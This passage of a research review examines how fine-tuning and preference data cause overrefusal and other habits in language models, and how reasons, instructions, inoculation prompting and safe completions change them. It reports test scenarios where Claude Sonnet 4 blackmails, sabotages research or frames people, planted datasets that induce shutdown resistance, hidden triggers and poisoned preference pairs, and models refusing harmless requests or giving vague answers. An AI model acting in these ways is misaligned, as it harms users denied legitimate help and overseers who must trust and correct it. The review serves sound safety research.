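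A second series of experiments varied the number of false invention claims, with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Removing the rest of the dataset also made the models less likely to deny true inventions, even though those prompts teach other kinds of pushback. The examples that most resemble a failure may therefore be only part of its cause. Deleting only the 250 prompts would leave a more general tendency to contradict users.

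The phrase "I hope it is correct" could be traced to the training data even more clearly. It ends the responses to over 100,000 two-part maths questions in the data, and 93% of responses to such questions contain it. Models trained without the phrase never used it, so it can't come from pretraining. Adding similar questions with the phrase removed from the responses made the models use it less often.

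These retraining tests stopped after supervised fine-tuning. To see what happens later, Murray and colleagues compared the versions of Tülu 3 that Ai2 released after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. They tracked three behaviours: very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, no introduction before code when the prompt says "Write a Python function", and a particular style of solution for maths questions with a long preamble. The behaviours generally persisted, but they became stronger in some cases and weaker in others, in no pattern the researchers could predict. The link between LaTeX and SymPy also remained after reinforcement learning on maths, although that training rewards correct answers and the invented output is often wrong.

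Larger models also showed the habits. Ai2 trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same supervised data, and the smallest showed them most consistently.

### Behaviours with no traceable source

Other attempts to trace behaviour have been less successful. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several standard attribution methods, including language-model raters, probes and gradient-based methods, on OLMo, another open model from Ai2. For most behaviours, removing the examples these methods selected worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contain "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the documents did not stop the model from telling users "Your feelings are valid".

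The methods did work when the researchers had planted misaligned examples among harmless ones, so the methods can find a cause that is confined to certain examples. Many habits of a general assistant may have no such source. The researchers reproduced most of these habits by training OLMo on only a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems. Fine-tuning on almost anything may bring out a way of responding that the model learned earlier. A habit of refusing questions about the iPhone 13 can probably be traced to particular examples, but a general tendency towards caution may not be.

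A cause can also be spread over many examples, none of which shows it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, scored each response *r* to a prompt *p* by

Δ = log *P*(*r* | *s*, *p*) − log *P*(*r* | *p*)

where *s* is an instruction such as "answer in Spanish". A positive score means that the instruction makes the response slightly more likely, even if the response has nothing to do with Spanish. In a preference dataset without any Spanish, they kept the pairs in which the chosen response's score exceeded the rejected one's by the most. A model trained on these pairs answered in Spanish. Each pair pushes the model only slightly, but thousands of small pushes in the same direction add up. TURF would probably miss such a cause, because it looks for training responses that resemble the failure.

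Researchers have traced at least one safety failure to examples in preference data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes to identify the responsible examples, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple probes of this kind perform about as well as much slower methods that estimate each example's effect on the model.

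### Predicting side effects before training

It would take less work to find a bad cue before training on it. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that training data meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, and it left that part out of Opus 4.8's training. Reading the data beforehand might not have helped. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets that look mostly ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as threatening users or acting distressed. In a test on 64 of the datasets, machine learning researchers named a behaviour that the dataset caused 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

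OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to cause. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, while guessing would score 12.5%. Some datasets failed to produce their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. So a developer who retrains once without a suspect chunk of data and sees the failure vanish should repeat the run before blaming the chunk.

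Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a forecaster for named failures such as sycophancy. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes a model towards the failure and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how common the failure was after earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80 on new datasets and stronger models than those used to build it. Leading models given the data and a direct question scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

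The forecasts are less clearly useful for cleaning the data. Using them to filter an ordinary dataset often reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but the improvement in simulated conversations was within the margin of error. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the model's activations instead of an auditor. They average the activations that the training examples produce, add a multiple of this average to the untrained model's activations on test questions, and see how its answers change. This takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. For data with a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted that Qwen3-14B would name pandas as its favourite animal 26% of the time, and the actual rate after training was 30%. But it predicted 22% for Ronald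 Reagan, and the actual rate was 98%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but the rate fell to 3%. The researchers also try several multiples and report the best result, which a developer couldn't do before training.

The tool most directly suited to refusals works on preference data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. For each kind of prompt *k* and each group of response features *m*, they compute

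Δ<sub>*k*,*m*</sub> = (average of *u*<sub>*m*</sub> over prompts of kind *k*) − (average of *u*<sub>*m*</sub> over all other prompts)

Here *u*<sub>*m*</sub> measures how much more strongly the features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the rejected response's features provides the baseline that TURF lacks. It also distinguishes two datasets that look alike when only refusals are counted. If annotators preferred refusals for unsafe requests, Δ for refusal is large on those prompts. If it is also large on harmless requests for advice, the data reward overrefusal.

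Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, Ai2's collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. Predictions for response features in general explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Predictions for features tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, perhaps because many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The tool also revealed pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, and the model did become less safe after training. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports that models trained on Tülu 3's preference data also became less safe.

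The prompts used to check the predictions came from Dolci itself. A developer could therefore use the tool to see which refusals a dataset rewards, but would still need separate conflict cases to learn how the model responds to requests that aren't in the dataset.

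## Can explanations or instructions in the training data point the model to intent?

The requests in a training set may not show whether a model should refuse because of violent wording or because of harmful intent. A developer could also write responses that explain what is harmful about a request, or add a system prompt that tells the model to ignore alarming words. If either method worked, it would partly replace counterexamples, which developers would otherwise have to collect.

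### Training on the reason without the refusal

Refusals in safety data often open with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim found this form in 1,922 of the 2,163 responses in a dataset from Bianchi and colleagues. They took 256 harmful requests from that dataset, had a language model rewrite the responses in several ways, and added 1,024 ordinary examples from Alpaca. They then fine-tuned four base models on each version. Every version used the same requests, so any difference in results between versions comes from the responses.

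The table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered. A generic reason mentions only "this kind of behavior", while a specific one names the action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal".

| Model | Refusal sentence, then reason | Reason, then refusal sentence | Generic reason only | Specific reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
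| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 54% | 60% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 61% | 60% | 72% |

Just moving the refusal sentence to the end improved results by 10 to 24 percentage points, and specific reasons did 12 to 14 points better than generic ones. Dropping the refusal sentence also helped in much larger models, raising the share from 50% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 42% to 79% for Qwen2.5 72B.

Length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, the responses were about as short as bare refusals, but the four smaller models still answered 69% to 74% of the safe prompts.

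Putting the stock opening "Thank you for asking!" before every reason lowered the share of safe prompts answered by 11 to 27 percentage points, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Only the safety examples had this opening, so the model could lower its loss by predicting from the request whether to use it. A violent word is probably enough for that prediction, but it is less useful for predicting a sentence about the dangers of blowing up a house, because that sentence also depends on what the user wants to blow up.

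Another experiment links the refusal sentence to particular words. Kim and Kim trained five versions of each model on the same requests and reasons, one version for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, they added a refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained that version's word. They then asked 50 harmless questions for each word. In all 20 combinations of model and word, the version with refusal sentences for that word answered fewer of the matching questions than the other four versions did on average. The mean gap was about 8 to 15 points, depending on the model.

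This is some of the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can make a word, or the topic that goes with it, trigger refusals. The effect also spread to other words. Llama 3.1 answered 60% of the harmless questions about money when its training data had no refusal sentences, but only 42% when the data paired refusal sentences with requests containing "kill".

Training on specific reasons alone, without a refusal sentence, seems to make models only slightly less safe. On two sets of openly harmful requests, models trained on a refusal sentence followed by a reason complied 0% to 3% of the time, and models trained on specific reasons alone complied 2% to 8% of the time. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the ranges were 0% to 2% and 0% to 5%. On four harder test sets, which include attempts to trick the model, training on reasons alone was no worse than training on both parts.

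The effect on general ability is less clear. Kim and Kim call the differences negligible, but Qwen2.5's accuracy on school maths was 69% with reasons alone, 76% with reasons and refusals together, and 82% with refusals alone. Gemma 2 did best with reasons alone, so these may be chance differences between training runs.

The reasons vary more than refusal sentences do, so the models may have benefited from that variety rather than from the reasons' content. Variety alone helped some models. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 55% for Llama 3.1, though it made no difference for Gemma 2. A fairer test of content would compare specific reasons with equally varied text that doesn't explain the harm.

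### Reasons in Anthropic's alignment training

Reasons also helped in a different kind of safety training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

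Kutasov and colleagues then improved the responses by generating new ones with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both the earlier and the new responses, but it discussed the ethics of its choice more often in the new ones. Training on the best version of these responses lowered misbehaviour to about 3%.

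In a third dataset, quite different from the test, users face an ethical dilemma and the assistant advises them, so the assistant has nothing to gain from misbehaving. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice had the same effect as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

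A likely reason is that a model can fit the first dataset by learning "don't blackmail people in stories like this one", but needs a more general rule to give advice on many dilemmas.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the responses' general quality. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, but rewriting can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. A model with better ethical reasoning might also recognise that killing a Python process harms nobody, but Kutasov and colleagues tested only for the model's own misconduct, not for false refusals of harmless requests with alarming words.

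### Naming the feature in the prompt

Instructions can state the intended feature outright. Si, Friedman and colleagues tested this without fine-tuning in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a prompt with 16 labelled examples and asked it to label a new text. In one test, the examples were positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the labels fit both sentiment and topic. When the two conflicted, as in a positive restaurant review, GPT-3 followed sentiment 92% of the time. When the prompt also included an instruction to classify by topic, it followed topic in 99% of these cases.

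Results were weaker across all the tasks, which included judging whether a comment is toxic and whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows results for less common intended features, such as a text's length or source. The first row gives the share of conflict cases in which the model followed the intended feature, and the other rows give the change in that share in percentage points.

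| Help in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction naming the feature | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Label words that describe the feature | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanation with each example | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Conflict cases as half of the examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

For the model trained to follow instructions, short template explanations, such as a statement that the review ends with an exclamation mark, worked better than eight counterexamples. Naming the feature helped mainly when the feature concerned meaning. In the sentence-pair task, naming the genre of the text moved the model more than 40 points towards that feature, but naming word overlap moved it about 4 points away from word overlap.

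This is mildly encouraging for refusals, because harmful intent concerns meaning and violent wording is closer to the surface. In the toxicity task, the models had no strong preference between toxicity and the other features, and every kind of help moved the instruction-trained model moderately towards toxicity. But these models are far weaker than current ones, and the experiments did not change their weights.

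The 37-feature study tested fine-tuning prompts that included an instruction, such as to classify passages by how many exact figures they contain and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt, these instructions moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in most of the 1,326 conditions, including most of those where the model had favoured the other feature. A few very strong features, such as leetspeak, had less influence when named, perhaps because their influence could hardly increase. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature also worked well for lying and the other safety features.

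A model can move towards one feature and still choose the other, and the write-up doesn't report how often the chosen feature changed. The instruction also stated which label went with which value, so a capable model could do the task by following the instruction, without learning anything from the examples. It might then go back to the stronger feature once the instruction is gone.

The same instructions barely changed the probes' outputs, even though each instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instructions changed the model's answers but hardly changed its activations on the passage. A developer who builds a safety monitor from a probe therefore can't correct the monitor by describing the intended feature in the prompt.

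### Training a model to switch features

*Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies et al., ICML 2025) introduces Focus Instruction Tuning, which trains a model to obey instructions to focus on or ignore particular features. Each training prompt can include such an instruction, and the correct label depends on it.

One example describes an old man helping a younger man remember a party, and asks who has trouble remembering things. If the instruction is to use the passage or ignore age, the correct label is the younger man. If the instruction is to focus on age, the correct label is the old man, the stereotyped answer.

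In a larger test on sentence pairs, Lamb and colleagues linked each genre of text to one of three labels. They trained Mistral, Llama and Vicuna models to use either the meaning of the sentences or the genre, as instructed. The models still followed the instructions when the link between genre and label changed, and when the genres were new.

Focus Instruction Tuning still needs counterexamples. In the training data, the label associated with the genre was correct only a third of the time, so two thirds of the examples were conflict cases. A developer with that many conflict cases for refusals could train on them directly with the correct responses. The method is more useful when the intended feature changes from one use to another. In a safety setting, letting users choose the feature could also be a weakness, since a user might tell the model to focus on polite wording and ignore harm.

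### Naming the unwanted behaviour instead

Inoculation prompting also adds an instruction to the training data, but the instruction asks for the behaviour that the developer does not want. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish" and the instruction was removed after training, the model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

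The instruction took the place of counterexamples, since the training data contained no English answers in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so the model has less to learn. Suppose the model gives a Spanish opening a probability *p* of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The size of the training gradient on that opening's raw score is 1 − *p*, so the instruction reduces it from 0.999 to 0.05. The instruction does not mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model still learns them.

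The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code or on two other narrow datasets, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without that prompt, but they still learned the narrow behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an instruction suppresses a behaviour better if it strongly brings out that behaviour before training. A developer can therefore compare many instructions without training a model on each one. Instructions that strongly bring out harmful behaviour can be hard to find. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the usual instructions often failed to produce bad advice or broad misalignment from models that had not yet been fine-tuned, perhaps because the models refused. Asking for a "villainous and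 wicked advisor" worked better.

### Is the behaviour gone or only tied to the prompt?

Inoculation makes the training prompts different from the prompts users write, so a model might learn the unwanted behaviour but show it only when the training instruction is present. If so, adding any fixed sentence to the training prompts could have a similar effect, and the wanted behaviour could disappear along with the unwanted one when that sentence is absent.

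Other researchers repeated seven of the experiments from the two papers, mostly with small Qwen models, and found signs of both. In one experiment, models learned to answer in French and in a playful tone. An instruction about playfulness suppressed both habits, and even irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about bismuth, suppressed some habits partly or completely. When the researchers used thousands of rewordings of the instruction instead of one fixed sentence, the French mostly came back and the playfulness rose only slightly.

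Rewording worked less well against emergent misalignment, removing most or all of the protection for insecure code and a dataset about cheating on tasks. For both datasets, misalignment also fell when the researchers trained with one ordinary system prompt and tested with another. Part of inoculation's apparent benefit must therefore come from the change of prompt, but the researchers could not tell how much. Irrelevant sentences suppressed neither habit in the Spanish and capitals experiment, so the size of this effect depends on the data.

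Tan and colleagues have evidence that the meaning of the instruction matters too. A prompt that closely resembled a successful one, but didn't mention the flaws in the code, did not prevent misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. Their wording was the same before and after, so the presence of a fixed sentence can't fully explain the effect.

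Some prompts can still bring out the behaviour after a successful inoculation. Tan and colleagues brought out broad misalignment with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. Dubiński and colleagues also found such triggers, although inoculation often lowered the rate of misaligned answers even when a trigger was present.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes leaving the instruction out of a small part of the data, which shows the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. This reduced leakage of the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but the model still misbehaved when a prompt explicitly asked it to.

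Refusals raise a further problem because word-based and intent-based refusals look exactly the same on the training data. Spanish and capitals, by contrast, are separate properties of a response, so the model can keep one and drop the other. If violent words and harmful intent always match in a dataset, the instruction "refuse any request that contains a violent word" already produces every refusal in it. Training would then have little to teach, and the model might not learn to refuse harmful requests at all. Leaving the instruction out of some examples would help only if violent words and harmful intent did not match in those examples, which would make them conflict cases again.

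Tan and colleagues weakened a link between an input and a behaviour. They trained a model to write insecure code whenever a special marker appeared in the request. Adding an instruction to the training data that described misbehaviour in response to "an unusual token" stopped the marker from causing broadly misaligned answers later. But all the behaviour linked to the marker was unwanted, whereas a violent word often accompanies requests the model should refuse.

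### Judging the answer instead of the intent

Older refusal training trains the model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, instead scores the model's response for safety and helpfulness and uses the product of the two scores as the reward.

Take a question about how thieves steal cars without a key. The table gives invented scores for three possible responses.

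| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General overview with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Working instructions for a particular model of car | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The overview gets the highest reward whether the user is a thief or a worried owner, so the model doesn't need to guess which. It has to recognise which details would materially help someone cause harm. This should be easier to learn than recognising intent in some respects, because the details are in the model's own response, whereas a user can hide their intent. For the courteous request about a relative's savings, the model can avoid harm by not writing a plan for taking the money, however innocent the request sounds.

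Yuan and colleagues used the method for GPT-5. They report, from both comparisons between production models and controlled experiments, that safety improved, especially on dual-use requests, the remaining failures were less severe, and responses were substantially more helpful. This is the strongest evidence that any of these methods works at the scale of a commercial model. But better average scores do not show which feature of a request determines how much detail the model gives.

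A proxy can still affect that choice. A model could learn to give vague answers whenever a request contains a violent word. If all such requests in training are harmful, a vague answer is always right, so the reward never corrects the habit. The model would then answer "How do I kill a Python process?" with general remarks about computer safety. Harmless requests with violent words would expose the problem during training, because vague answers to them would score low on helpfulness.

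Vague answers are also harder to count than refusals. Kim and Kim found many replies to harmless prompts that seemed to comply but withheld what the user wanted. A lenient judge counted 81% of XSTest's safe prompts as answered, while human reviewers of the same responses counted 74%. If a developer switches to safe completions, refusals could therefore fall while some of the overcaution remains as vague answers.

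### Which methods have been tried on refusals?

Only two of these methods have direct evidence on refusals, and their costs differ.

| Method | Evidence on refusals | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons without refusal sentences | Fewer false refusals in eight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters | Slightly more compliance with openly harmful requests, and no plain statement that the model is refusing |
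| Responses with ethical reasoning | None | A strong model has to write and revise every response |
| Naming the intended feature | None on the choice between wording and intent | The effect may depend on keeping the instruction in use |
| Focus Instruction Tuning | None | Needs many conflict cases, and users might misuse the switch |
| Inoculation prompting | None | May suppress the wanted behaviour and leave hidden triggers |
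| Safe completions | Better safety and helpfulness in GPT-5 | Needs reliable graders, and can replace refusals with vague answers |

Removing refusal sentences is the easiest change to try, because a developer can rewrite the responses in an existing dataset without collecting new requests. However, this adds no examples to the empty cells of the grid. Even with specific reasons in the training responses, Kim and Kim's models failed to answer 17% to 28% of XSTest's safe prompts. The harmful prompts in their main tests were also mostly direct, so the results provide little evidence about harmful requests in mild language.

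A more useful experiment would start with data in which violent wording and harmful intent always occur together. Researchers could then add specific reasons, an instruction naming intent, or a few hundred counterexamples, and test each model on harmless requests with violent wording and harmful requests without it. The results would show how many counterexamples a good explanation can replace.
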